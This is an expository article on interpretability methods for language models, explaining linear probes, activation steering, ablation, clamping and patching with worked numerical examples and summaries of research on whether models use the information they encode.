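# Combining Activation Steering with Linear Probes to Test How Language Models Use Information

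## Hidden states, linear probes and steering

Linear probing and activation steering are techniques for studying the inside of a language model, a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the text so far. A linear probe predicts some property of the text, such as whether a statement is true, from numbers the network computes partway through processing it. Steering changes those numbers while the network runs, so that an experimenter can see whether the output changes. Both techniques use simple vector arithmetic, often with the same vector, so experimenters can combine them by changing one piece of information inside the model and then using probes to find out what else has changed.

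### From a prompt to a prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Suppose one of them receives the prompt "Rome is in". It first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary; assume that each of the three words here is one token. A lookup table turns each token into a vector, its embedding, and the vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe each layer as a pair of additions. For each token, an attention block computes a weighted sum of information from that token and the ones before it, and adds the result to the token's vector. A feed-forward block then passes that single vector through a small network and adds its output as well. This is how the vector at "in" can come to carry something about Rome.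 (Models also rescale vectors before each block, which the arithmetic below leaves out.)

A token's hidden state after a given layer is the running total of its embedding and the outputs of all attention and feed-forward blocks up to and including that layer. Many papers call this vector the residual-stream activation. Each token has one hidden state per layer, so a three-token prompt produces 72 of them in Qwen 3.5-2B, a small model with 24 layers. Each hidden state has 2,048 numbers.

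Only one of the 72 hidden states, that of "in" after the last layer, feeds directly into the prediction. The model multiplies it by a matrix to get one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. If the vocabulary held only "Italy", "France" and "Spain", with logits 6, 3 and 2, the probabilities would be 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. Adding 10 to all three logits would leave these probabilities unchanged, so a single logit means little by itself. The difference between two logits determines how probable one token is relative to the other. "Italy" leads "France" by 3, which makes it e³, or about 20, times as probable. Such a difference is a convenient output readout, a score taken from the model's output.

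### Directions and the linear representation hypothesis

A direction is a vector v of length 1 in the space of hidden states. The component of a hidden state h along v is the dot product v·h. According to the linear representation hypothesis, concepts correspond to directions. For example, one direction might represent positive sentiment and another French text, and the component along each would measure how strongly that concept is present. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes the idea as a sum, h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, with one vector for each concept that the hidden state encodes. In an older form of the idea, which concerns single words, the vector for "queen" is close to the vector for "king" plus a fixed male-to-female vector.

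The linear representation hypothesis is less settled than its popularity suggests. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted two new papers that used the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025, and found that a large share of the work they reviewed assumes the hypothesis to justify linear tools. The strong form, that models represent all features as directions, has known counterexamples. For example, some models represent the days of the week on a circle, whereas a line would put Sunday and Monday at opposite ends although they are neighbours. The evidence is good for the weak form, that models represent some features as directions, but Lee and colleagues object that it cannot be refuted, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample was not among the "some".

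Their remedy is to state the claim for one feature, in one model, at one layer, on one set of texts. That seems right, given how much the findings vary from case to case. In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, for instance, researchers found a linear relation between countries and their capitals but none between companies and their chief executives. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise concludes that there is a family of hypotheses, each with a different criterion for treating representations as the same. An experiment with probes and steering needs only one concept to have a usable direction in one model at one layer.

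Even then, the directions may not be independent. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a space of d dimensions can contain at most d mutually perpendicular directions. If a model represents more than d concepts, some of their directions must overlap, and pushing the hidden state along one direction also moves it along the directions that overlap with it.

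### Training and scoring a linear probe

A linear probe is a direction and a threshold. To make one, an experimenter collects labeled texts, say true statements (label 1) and false ones (label 0), runs the model on each, and stores the hidden state h at a chosen layer and token. The token is usually the last one, since each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, and so only the last can draw on the whole text. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) does this at every layer and fits a separate predictor to each, with logistic regression as one option. Logistic regression fits weights w so that w·h tends to be high for one class and low for the other. Dividing w by its length gives the direction.

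A simpler method, which needs no search, uses the mean difference, which is the average hidden state of class 1 minus the average hidden state of class 0. For example, if hidden states had only two numbers, and true statements averaged (4, 5) and false ones (1, 1), the mean difference would be (3, 4). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction v = (0.6, 0.8). The average true statement then has a probe score v·h of 6.4 and the average false one has a score of 1.4, so a natural threshold is the midpoint, 3.9. A new statement with hidden state (2, 1) scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0, so the probe labels it false. Logistic regression and the mean difference generally give different directions, and the direction that predicts labels better may be less effective for steering.

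The experimenter must score the probe on held-out texts, which were not used to fit it, because a regression with 2,048 weights and a few hundred examples can often separate its training texts perfectly even when the labels are random. Accuracy, the share of held-out texts that the probe labels correctly, depends partly on the mix of classes. Beaglehole and colleagues tested detectors of hallucinations (made-up content) on Llama-3.1-8B. Logistic probes at the best single layer reached 92.8% accuracy on the HaluEval benchmark and 57.8% on the FAVA benchmark. Llama itself, when prompted to judge the FAVA texts, got 54.3% right without correctly flagging any hallucinations, so the probe's 57.8% is a weak result.

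A common alternative that needs no threshold is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen text with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen text without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. If two true statements score 3 and 1 and two false ones score 2 and 0, the true statement scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

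Probes for some concepts score almost perfectly. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, examined three chat models with 8 to 12 billion parameters at a layer a little before the middle. They tested truthfulness with true and false answers to questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark, and sentiment with positive and negative Yelp reviews. Their best probes reached held-out AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98 in all three models on both concepts, while the plain mean difference scored between 0.60 and 0.89. Such high scores show that hidden states correlate with the labels, but the model may still not use the information.

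### Steering, ablation and clamping

A directional intervention changes a hidden state only along v. The two-number example illustrates all three basic forms. Let v = (0.6, 0.8) as before, and consider two hidden states, h = (2, 1) with score 2.0 and k = (5, 4) with score 6.2.

Steering adds a multiple of the direction v to the hidden state, so h' = h + αv. With α = 3, h becomes (2 + 1.8, 1 + 2.4) = (3.8, 3.4). Its score rises by 3, to 5.0, and the probe now labels the statement true. Ablation removes the component along v, giving h' = h − (v·h)v = (2, 1) − 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), which scores 0. Clamping sets the component to a chosen value c, using h' = h + (c − v·h)v. With c at the threshold, 3.9, the hidden state moves by 1.9v to (3.14, 2.52).

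| Intervention | Formula | h = (2, 1), score 2.0 | k = (5, 4), score 6.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, α = 3 | h' = h + αv | (3.8, 3.4), score 5.0 | (6.8, 6.4), score 9.2 |
| Ablation | h' = h − (v·h)v | (0.8, −0.6), score 0 | (1.28, −0.96), score 0 |
| Clamping, c = 3.9 | h' = h + (c − v·h)v | (3.14, 2.52), score 3.9 | (3.62, 2.16), score 3.9 |

Steering shifts both hidden states by the same amount, so their scores still differ by 4.2. Ablation and clamping remove this difference, so later layers can no longer use the components along v to distinguish h from k. All three interventions leave the components perpendicular to v unchanged. *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026) expresses this as a change of basis. The intervention rotates the axes until v is one of them, changes that one coordinate, and rotates the axes back.

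Ablation is clamping with c = 0, and zero is not always a neutral value. In the example, the average false statement scores 1.4, so ablation makes both hidden states score as more false than the average false statement. *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) avoids this by subtracting the average hidden state μ before projecting, h' = h − (v·(h − μ))v. The paper calls this ablation, but in the terms used here it is clamping to the average component, c = v·μ. Ablation can also be partial, as in *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (2026), which multiplies the removed part by a factor between 0 and 1. Clamping can be conditional. The "activation capping" in *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) clamps the component only when it leaves its normal range. The direction used is the average hidden state of a chat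 model in its default assistant role minus its average across many other roles.

The formulas don't specify where to steer or how strongly. Lu and colleagues steer at one middle layer and at every token, whereas Beaglehole and colleagues add a vector at every layer. The same α can have a large effect in one model and a small effect in another. Sadeghi and Becker therefore set α to a fraction of the length of the hidden state, but they still used fractions ten times smaller for Gemma, whose hidden states are much longer than those of the other two models. Stronger steering also causes more side effects, which are changes in anything other than the target.

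Srivastav's experiments on output language applied these operations to Qwen 3.5-2B. The direction came from the hidden states of 20,000 pairs of English and Chinese sentences. Without steering, English prompts produced no Chinese. A strong push along the direction at layer 18 raised the share of Chinese characters to 0.994, while a push of the same size in a random direction raised it only to 0.027. With Chinese prompts, the share started at 0.890. Clamping to the average at early and middle layers left it at that level, while clamping at the last layer cut it to 0.176 and shifted the text towards English. The steering result is more convincing than the clamping result, because steering at the last layer tended to make the model repeat itself.

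### Patching, prompting and fine-tuning

Activation patching is closely related to these operations and easily confused with them. It copies a whole hidden state, or the whole output of one component, from another run of the model. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, the experimenter runs the model on "Paris is in" and saves the output of one feed-forward block, then runs it on "Rome is in" and replaces that block's output with the saved vector. The prediction changes from "Italy" to "France". The vector evidently carried information that affects the prediction, but it also carried everything else the block had computed about Paris. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) states that replacing an entire hidden state locates important information without identifying which feature in the state matters.

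In the example, patching k over h replaces h entirely with (5, 4). Copying only the component along v gives h + (6.2 − 2.0)v = (4.52, 4.36), which has the same score as k and leaves the rest of h unchanged. Ferrando and colleagues describe this as patching a one-dimensional subspace. The arithmetic is the same as clamping with c set to the score from the other run.

Prompting and fine-tuning are the usual ways to control a model, and *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that compares them with methods that act on hidden states. Changing the prompt changes the tokens and can change every hidden state that follows. This can show that the model is sensitive to something in the input, but it does not isolate the internal variable responsible. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so the experimenter ends up studying a somewhat different network. A directional intervention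 keeps the prompt and weights fixed and changes one component of the hidden state, at layers and tokens the experimenter chooses.

### Reading and writing together

Probes read information from a model's hidden states and steering changes those states, so each method might answer questions the other leaves open. For example, *Stories in Space* (2026) steered a model at a single layer along a probe's direction for happiness, but the model's behaviour did not change. The output alone could not show whether steering had failed to change the hidden states or the change had faded in later layers. Probes at later layers showed that the change was present at the steered layer and disappeared within a few layers. When the experimenters steered at a range of layers instead, the change lasted to the output.

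In that work, the probes tracked the same concept that the experimenters steered. They could also have tracked a different concept, related to the first by meaning or by the logic of the task. What can experimenters learn about how a model uses its information by changing one variable inside it and measuring the pattern of changes in others, including its output?

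## Information a model encodes and information it uses

A model encodes a property of a text if an observer can predict the property from the model's hidden states. It uses the property in a task if its behaviour depends causally on the part of the hidden states that carries the property. Linear probes test for encoding and interventions test for use, but both can give misleading results.

### Definitions and a hard case

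The broadest definition of encoding comes from information theory. The mutual information between a property Z and a hidden state h is I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h), where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z in bits and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows h. Suppose Z is a noun's number. If singular and plural nouns are equally common, H(Z) is 1 bit. If the hidden state always leaves an observer 90% sure of the number, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the state carries 0.53 bits of information about it.

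Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, counts any value above zero as carrying information. Experimenters usually test the narrower claim that a model linearly encodes Z at a given layer and token. This means that a linear probe there predicts Z on held-out texts better than always guessing the most common label. As *Probing Classifiers* (2021) points out, the probe's accuracy depends on the probe and its dataset as well as on the model.

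Testing whether a model uses Z requires an intervention. The experimenter changes the part of the model's state that carries Z and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as expected for the new value of Z.

A constructed example shows how a model can encode something without using it. In "The keys to the cabinet are rusty", the verb must agree with "keys". "Cabinet" is an attractor, an intervening noun with the opposite grammatical number. Suppose a model's hidden state just before the verb is (a, b), where a is 1 if the subject is plural and −1 if it is singular, and b encodes the grammatical number of the nearest noun in the same way. Suppose the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" equals 3b.

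| Words before the verb | Hidden state (a, b) | Output readout, 3b | Verb chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinets | (1, 1) | 3 | are |
| The keys to the cabinet | (1, −1) | −3 | is (wrong) |
| The key to the cabinets | (−1, 1) | 3 | are (wrong) |
| The key to the cabinet | (−1, −1) | −3 | is |

A probe with direction (1, 0) and threshold 0 identifies the subject's number in all four cases. Steering along (1, 0) changes only a, which has no effect on the verb. Steering by 2 along (0, 1) turns (1, −1) into (1, 1) and switches the verb to "are". The model therefore encodes the subject's number but doesn't use it to choose the verb. The model might still use the number for another task, such as choosing between "it" and "they" in the next sentence, so any claim about use must be specific to a task. *Representation in LLMs* makes the general point that a medium can vary along more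 dimensions than the operations on it are sensitive to.

*Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018) reports a similar result for a recurrent network that learned to recover the suffixes of Basque words. The network's states largely contained the information needed for the correct suffix even when it predicted a wrong one. The probes that detected this information were themselves networks with two hidden layers, so they may have combined pieces of information that the original network never combined.

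### Why probe accuracy does not show use

A probe can succeed on information that the hidden state h merely inherits from the input sentence s. The model computes h from s, and by the data-processing inequality, this computation can lose information about a property Z but cannot add any, so I(Z; s) ≥ I(Z; h). In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue that the two quantities are equal for BERT, a transformer that predicts missing words from the words on both sides. Two different sentences almost never give BERT exactly the same vectors, so in principle one could reconstruct the sentence from them. The vectors then carry exactly as much information about any property as the sentence does, whether or not BERT uses that property.

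A strong probe may also compute the label itself, in which case its high accuracy is evidence about the probe's abilities rather than the model's. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, imagine a model that receives a list of moves in the board game Othello but doesn't track the board. A powerful enough probe could recover the moves from the model's activations, learn the rules from its training labels, and compute the position of every piece.

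Finally, the label may correlate with something else that the model uses. In sentences without attractors, the constructed model's a and b are always equal, so a probe along (0, 1) would predict the subject's number perfectly even though b tracks the nearest noun. Yetman describes a real case in which Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on the hidden states of a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model to separate true from false statements. The probes were between 72% and 97% accurate, but did much worse on negated versions of the statements, in some cases below chance. They had probably found a feature that correlated with truth only in the original statements.

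*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that models can encode linguistic properties even when the task they learned doesn't require them. High probe accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model uses a property, even when the probe is simple and the label is the right one.

### Control tasks and conditional probing

Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from its own ability to learn a task rather than from information in the hidden states. In a control task, researchers give each word an arbitrary label, such as 7 for every occurrence of "cabinet", and train the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The probe can succeed only by memorizing each word's label. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. If one probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 92% on the control, its selectivity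 is 5 points. A simpler probe that scores 94% and 70% has a selectivity of 24 points, so it gives better evidence that the hidden states encode parts of speech, despite its lower accuracy.

Pimentel and colleagues reject the reasoning behind this measure. Any probe's performance gives a lower bound on the mutual information, so the most accurate probe gives the best estimate, however complex it is. They see no difference between a probe learning a task and a representation encoding the relevant structure. *Pareto Probing* (2020) takes a middle position, treating accuracy and simplicity as two goals to trade off because researchers can game either one alone.

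Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) argue in *Conditional probing* that mutual information is the wrong thing to estimate. An encrypted document carries the same amount of information about its topic as the readable version, but it is useless to someone without the key. They instead measure usable information, which is how much a restricted family of functions, such as linear ones, can extract. This seems the better choice for questions about use, because a model's later layers also have limited computing power. Yetman similarly argues that if a small linear probe can extract something, the more powerful network downstream could too. This shows only that the information is available, not that the model uses it. A linear probe's failure also doesn't show that the information is missing, since later layers might extract it non-linearly.

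Conditional probing addresses inheritance from the input. The experimenter chooses a baseline B, usually the word's embedding before any context has entered. One probe receives B and the hidden state together, and another receives B and a vector of zeros. The result is the difference between their performances:

Perf([B; h]) − Perf([B; 0]).

This measures what the hidden state adds to the baseline. Subtracting the score of a probe on B from the score of a probe on h can give the wrong answer. Suppose a layer encodes part of speech for ambiguous words, such as "love", but has discarded it for unambiguous ones. A probe on that layer alone would do worse than a probe on the embeddings, even though the layer contains information the embeddings lack.

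The choice of baseline affects how much information a probe appears to find. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with a baseline that used only word identity in eleven languages, and BERT gave a higher estimate of part-of-speech information in only five. Most of what a part-of-speech probe finds may therefore come from the word itself. Hewitt and colleagues examined ELMo, an older language model with two contextual layers. Simple subtraction gave 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information beyond the embedding for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so much of the apparent loss between layers was a loss of information that the embedding already supplied.

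Neither repair tests whether the model uses the information. In the constructed model, the embedding of "cabinet" does not contain the grammatical number of "keys", so conditional probing would correctly find that the hidden state adds it, even though the verb would not depend on it.

### Why a change in the output is not enough

Steering tests causal influence directly, but the influence may come from something other than the intended concept. Suppose an experimenter collects sentences for the constructed model, half with plural subjects, and the subject and the nearest noun have the same number in 80% of them. The average hidden state is (1, 0.6) for plural subjects and (−1, −0.6) for singular ones. The difference between these averages is (2, 1.2), which normalizes to the direction v = (0.86, 0.51). Used as a probe with a threshold of 0, v also labels the subject's number correctly in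 all four cases in the table.

The experimenter steers "The keys to the cabinet" along v with α = 3. The hidden state moves from (1, −1) to about (3.57, 0.54), the output readout rises from −3 to 1.6, and the model switches to "are". The whole effect comes from the part of v that lies along b, although it looks as if the model has used the subject's number. The probe along (1, 0) was equally accurate, but steering along it did not change the readout.

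The output also doesn't show which steps produced the effect. In a transformer, an added vector stays in the running total unless later blocks cancel it. Part of it can reach the final matrix directly and raise the logit of "are" without affecting any step that works out agreement. Alternatively, later blocks may use the changed state to recompute several other properties before the model produces the verb. Both routes can produce the same change in the logits.

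Experimenters can better test whether a model uses information if they predict specifically how an edit will change its behavior. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest giving a model the prompt "I ate these" and changing its internal representation of "these" from plural to singular. If the model uses that information, "apple" should become more likely relative to "apples". Yetman similarly argues that removing part-of-speech information should make it harder for the model to identify parts of speech. If the model instead has trouble telling dogs from horses, the experimenter has changed something else.

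An ablation that leaves the output unchanged is also ambiguous. If two components of a hidden state can each produce the right verb, ablating one leaves the verb unchanged, even though the model normally uses both. Yetman compares this to a house that burns down from a simultaneous grease fire and lightning strike, either of which would have been enough.

### Harding's three criteria

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes three criteria for saying that a model represents a property in a task, each with a natural experimental test.

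| Criterion | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The hidden states carry information about Z | Train a probe for Z and compare it with a baseline |
| Use | The system uses this information to perform the task | Remove or alter the information and measure performance |
| Misrepresentation | A hidden state could, at least in principle, misrepresent Z for some input | Edit the state until the probe gives the wrong value of Z, and check whether the behaviour fits that value |

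The subject's number in the constructed model passes only the test for information. The other component, b, is harder to classify because when the model writes "The keys to the cabinet is", b might correctly represent the nearest noun or misrepresent the subject. Steering b produces the same result either way, so an experimenter would need further evidence about what b tracks across many sentences.

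Harding also recognizes that one pattern of activity can carry several properties. Her control condition therefore requires that an intervention on Z leave the predictions of probes for another property, Y, approximately unchanged. This condition already combines changing one variable with reading another, but it does so to check that the intervention was selective.

Yetman accepts the criteria for information and use in a modified form, but argues that misrepresentation shouldn't be a criterion. The reason for including it is that correct representation should explain success and misrepresentation should explain failure. Yetman replies that this depends on how the system uses the representation. A driver who consistently holds an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will consistently get lost, while a map that is correct only about the highways will serve a driver who stays on them.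 Yetman adds that knowledge is a representational state that by definition cannot be false.

Yetman's examples show that accuracy alone cannot explain success, but they are less effective against the older reason for the criterion. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) sets out this traditional view, that representation differs from mere information because it can be false. Information in this sense, such as the information smoke carries about fire, is always true. Yetman's faulty map illustrates the difference, since it still represents the streets it shows incorrectly.

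The dispute has little effect on which experiments to run, because Yetman's conditions require behaviour to change appropriately when an experimenter alters the state, which is close to the table's test for misrepresentation. A disagreement about tasks matters more. Harding ties each representation to one task, while Yetman expects a representation to explain behaviour across many tasks, as a map explains how someone can travel between any two points in a city. An experiment on a single task can therefore support Harding's claim, but Yetman's also needs evidence from other tasks.

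### Early experiments that joined reading and intervening

In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) used probes to diagnose and correct a language model's errors in subject-verb agreement. Their model was an LSTM with two layers of 650 units. An LSTM is a recurrent network that processes one word at a time and carries its state forward in a hidden activation and a memory cell. The test contained 41 English sentences and nine nonsense variants of each, with at least three words between subject and verb. The LSTM preferred the correct verb form in 78.1% of the original sentences and 70.7% of the nonsense ones.

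The probes predicted whether the main verb should be singular or plural. On the second layer's memory cell, they averaged 91% accuracy in sentences where the LSTM chose the right verb and 65% where it chose the wrong one. The constructed model, by contrast, encodes the subject's number perfectly even when it makes mistakes. When the LSTM chose the wrong verb, probe accuracy was already lower at the subject, and it fell below chance after an attractor. Accuracy below chance suggests that the state often carried the attractor's number instead of the subject's.

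Giulianelli and colleagues then paused the LSTM just after the subject and changed its hidden activations and memory cells to bring the probes' predictions closer to the correct answer. The change was larger when the probe's error was larger. For example, suppose the subject is plural and a logistic-regression probe with weights w gives "plural" a probability of 0.3. The error is 0.7, so a step size of 0.5 moves the state by 0.5 × 0.7 × w = 0.35w. This steers the state along the probe's direction.

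The LSTM then processed the rest of the sentence normally. Its accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on the original sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on the nonsense ones. The edit had little effect on its predictions for other words. The improvement in probe accuracy persisted at later words, sometimes grew, and appeared in parts of the LSTM that the experimenters had not edited directly.

This is good evidence that the edited states influenced the verb, since general damage to the network would hardly make it more accurate. However, the intervention used the correct answer for each sentence, so the gain doesn't measure how well the LSTM could correct its own errors. It also doesn't show that the probe had isolated the subject's number from everything correlated with it.

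Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, instead removed information that probes could detect. They trained a linear probe for a property on BERT's final hidden states, removed the directions it used, and trained a new probe on what remained. They repeated this until a probe did barely better than always guessing the most common label, then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

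The table gives their results for unmasked text, where BERT sees the word it has to predict. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

| Property | Probe accuracy (commonest label) | Directions removed | Word accuracy before | After random removal | After removing the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 (11.4) | 738 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5 (13.2) | 585 | 94.1 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
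| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 (31.8) | 264 | 94.1 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named entity | 93.5 (86.1) | 133 | 94.0 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Phrase start | 85.1 (59.3) | 36 | 94.0 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| Phrase end | 83.1 (58.5) | 22 | 94.0 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Probes easily detected the starts and ends of phrases, but removing this information slightly improved word prediction. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with the effect of removal, though six is too few to establish much about the relationship in general.

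The result for coarse parts of speech is the most convincing evidence of use. Removing this information lowered accuracy by 32 points, compared with about 4 for removing random directions. The errors also matched the missing information. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted, BERT replaced words such as "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final". It predicted nouns or verbs in place of 3,982 of 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, up from 200 before the removal.

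The evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations is much weaker than the 87-point drop suggests. BERT's hidden states have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions destroys most of the state, and removing as many random directions lowered accuracy by 82 points. When the predicted word was masked, accuracy was 4.7% whether the directions removed were random or encoded grammatical relations.

The finding about phrases is also narrow, because it comes from an intervention on the final hidden state. The only step left after that is turning the state into word scores, so an earlier layer may already have used the phrase boundaries. With the predicted word hidden, removing information about phrase starts and ends lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random directions. Removal at middle layers had the largest effect. BERT apparently uses phrase boundaries a little,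 mostly before the final layer.

Elazar and colleagues also removed properties at earlier layers and trained new probes on later layers. When they removed coarse parts of speech from one of the first seven layers of unmasked BERT, the new probes lost only 6 to 13 points. The later layers had recovered much of the property from information that the linear method left behind. Like Giulianelli and colleagues, they probed for the same property they had changed.

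Researchers have since moved from LSTMs and BERT to much larger transformers, and from edits based on a probe's error for each sentence to steering and activation patching. Goldstein and Levinstein list a newer method for removing information, LEACE, which uses least squares to find what to erase. Dictionary learning trains a separate network to find many directions without labels. Yetman describes how researchers clamped a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet to ten times its original value, after which the model's output mentioned the bridge unprompted and even described the model as the bridge. Dictionary learning is easier to apply at scale, but Yetman cites evidence that probes detect representations more reliably. Linear probes have therefore remained in use longer than the interventions first paired with them. An experimenter who can already edit a single direction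 needs only one more probe to check a second property.

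## Steering one variable and reading another

The combined test steers one variable inside a model, A, and measures the effect on a related variable, B, and on the output. Suppose a model completes the prompt "It rained all night. This morning you should drive" and gives "slowly" a higher probability than "fast". A could be whether it rained, and B whether the road is wet. If the model infers a wet road from the rain and uses that to choose its answer, steering away from rain should lower both the probe score for a wet road and the probability of "slowly" relative to "fast". But rain also reduces visibility, so the model could choose "slowly" without using any information about the road.

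### The procedure

1. Choose A and B, and predict which way B and the output will move.
2. Fit a steering direction v_A and probe weights w_B on separate sets of labeled texts.
3. Add αv_A to the hidden state at an early layer while the model runs on new prompts.
4. Measure B's probe score at later layers and the output readout, and subtract the values from an unsteered run on the same prompt.
5. Repeat for several strengths α, both positive and negative.

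Using separate texts to train the direction for A and the probe for B matters because A and B are related. Rain and wet roads usually occur together, so a probe for wet roads may detect rain instead if it shares its training texts with the rain direction. Two separate samples of ordinary writing don't fully solve this, since both contain the same correlation. It is better if B's texts also include cases where the two don't occur together, such as dry roads in tunnels during storms and wet roads after burst pipes.

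The prompts for the final test should also be new. Walsh and Barkett (2026) used three separate sets of prompts in *Representation Without Control*, which studied whether Gemma 3 4B, a small language model, represents a gain or loss as still open or already settled. They computed a mean difference from 756 matched pairs, tested it as a probe on another 756 pairs, and then steered the model on 648 prompts that asked it to place a bet or choose an investment risk. In *CausalGym*, a benchmark of 29 grammatical tasks, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) fitted directions on 400 examples per task and tested them on 100 others.

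B's score is most informative some layers after the steered one, because at the steered layer the model has not yet computed anything from the change. The gap may have to be small. Lee and colleagues cite work on a 28-layer model in which both probing and steering were most effective at the 15th layer. If steering A and probing for B both work best near the middle, an experimenter can steer A a few layers before that point and read B at every layer after the steered one.

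One way to choose a realistic strength is to use a value from another run of the model. Arora and colleagues ran a model on "The author near the senators" and clamped one component of its hidden state to the value it had on "The authors near the senators". This keeps the component within its natural range. A fixed α can push it outside that range, so it helps to try several values. Walsh and Barkett used five strengths from −50 to 150 in addition to the unsteered run.

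Steering in both directions helps separate a directional effect from general disruption. If α = 2 raises B's score by 1.8 and α = −2 lowers it by 1.4, the part of the change that reverses with the sign of α is half the difference between the two changes, or 1.6. The part that stays the same is half their sum, or 0.2. If the score instead rises by 1.8 in both cases, it is probably responding to the disturbance rather than to rain. Such an experiment also needs other controls.

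### The output as a probed variable

The usual output readout is already the score of a linear probe. Let h be the last hidden state after the model's final normalisation, and let u₁ and u₂ be the rows for "slowly" and "fast" in the matrix that turns h into logits. The difference between their logits is

u₁·h − u₂·h = (u₁ − u₂)·h.

This is a dot product of fixed weights with a hidden state, just like w_B·h. If "slowly" and "fast" were the only two tokens, softmax would reduce to logistic regression, giving "slowly" a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−w·h)), where w = u₁ − u₂. However, a researcher fits w_B to labels, while the model learned its output weights by training to predict text.

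In *Observable Propagation*, Dunefsky and Cohan (2023) call any weighted sum of logits an "observable" and trace it back through the network. For a linear step that turns x into Wx, an observable n has the value n·(Wx) = (Wᵀn)·x, where Wᵀ is W with rows and columns exchanged. Wᵀn is therefore a probe on the earlier state x for the eventual output, and finding it requires no labeled data. Normalisation steps are not linear, but Dunefsky and Cohan found nearly the same directions when they ignored them, with cosine similarities of at least 0.998 (identical directions have a similarity of 1).

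*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) runs a model once on each question and takes two readings from that run, one with a fitted probe and one with the model's output layer.

An ordinary steering experiment is a combined test that reads only the model's output. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes another such test, "causal probing", in which researchers alter a representation that a probe has detected and measure the effect on behaviour. The full combined test also takes readings from the layers between the intervention and the output.

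The parallel isn't perfect, even for a choice between two tokens. The output weights give the logit difference, which is the model's preference between the tokens, but B's fitted probe may have learned something that merely correlates with wet roads. If the two readouts disagree, B's probe is therefore the first one to doubt.

### Probabilities, generated text and judges

The analogy is weaker when experimenters measure something other than a logit difference. Probabilities are the mildest case, but even there the same internal effect can look small in one prompt and decisive in another. Suppose steering adds 3.4 to the logit difference in two prompts, each with only two possible answers. The probability of "slowly" rises from 0.2% to 6.9% in a prompt where the difference starts at −6, and from 50% to 96.8% in one where it starts at 0.

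Arora and colleagues avoid this by using the log odds-ratio, the logarithm of the factor by which an intervention multiplies the odds of one answer over another. The softmax denominators cancel, so the log odds-ratio equals the change in the logit difference. A value of 3.4 means the odds grew by a factor of e^3.4, or about 30, whatever they were before the intervention.

Generated text is harder to treat as a probe score because each new token becomes part of the model's input. Once the steered and unsteered runs differ by one word, B's score at later tokens reflects the difference in text as well as the steering. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, approximate the effect on a passage by adding up the predicted changes in next-token probabilities at each position.

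Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, instead fix two complete responses in advance, such as a prose answer and a verse answer to "What is time?". They replace the output of one attention head, a component of an attention block, with its value from a run where the prompt asked for verse, and measure how much this raises the probability of the verse response relative to the prose one. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the measurement still comes entirely from the model. But it is no longer a linear score of one hidden state, and it covers only two particular texts. Steering could make the model much more likely to write verse without raising the probability of that particular poem.

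The analogy mostly fails with a judge model, because another network scores the words using its own weights and may respond to features of the text unrelated to the answer. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues describe such judgments as expensive, subjective and difficult to relate to internal activations. Automatic checks also have problems. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a verifier gave one steered setting a score of 0.276 even though 98.3% of the outputs in that setting were repetition loops.

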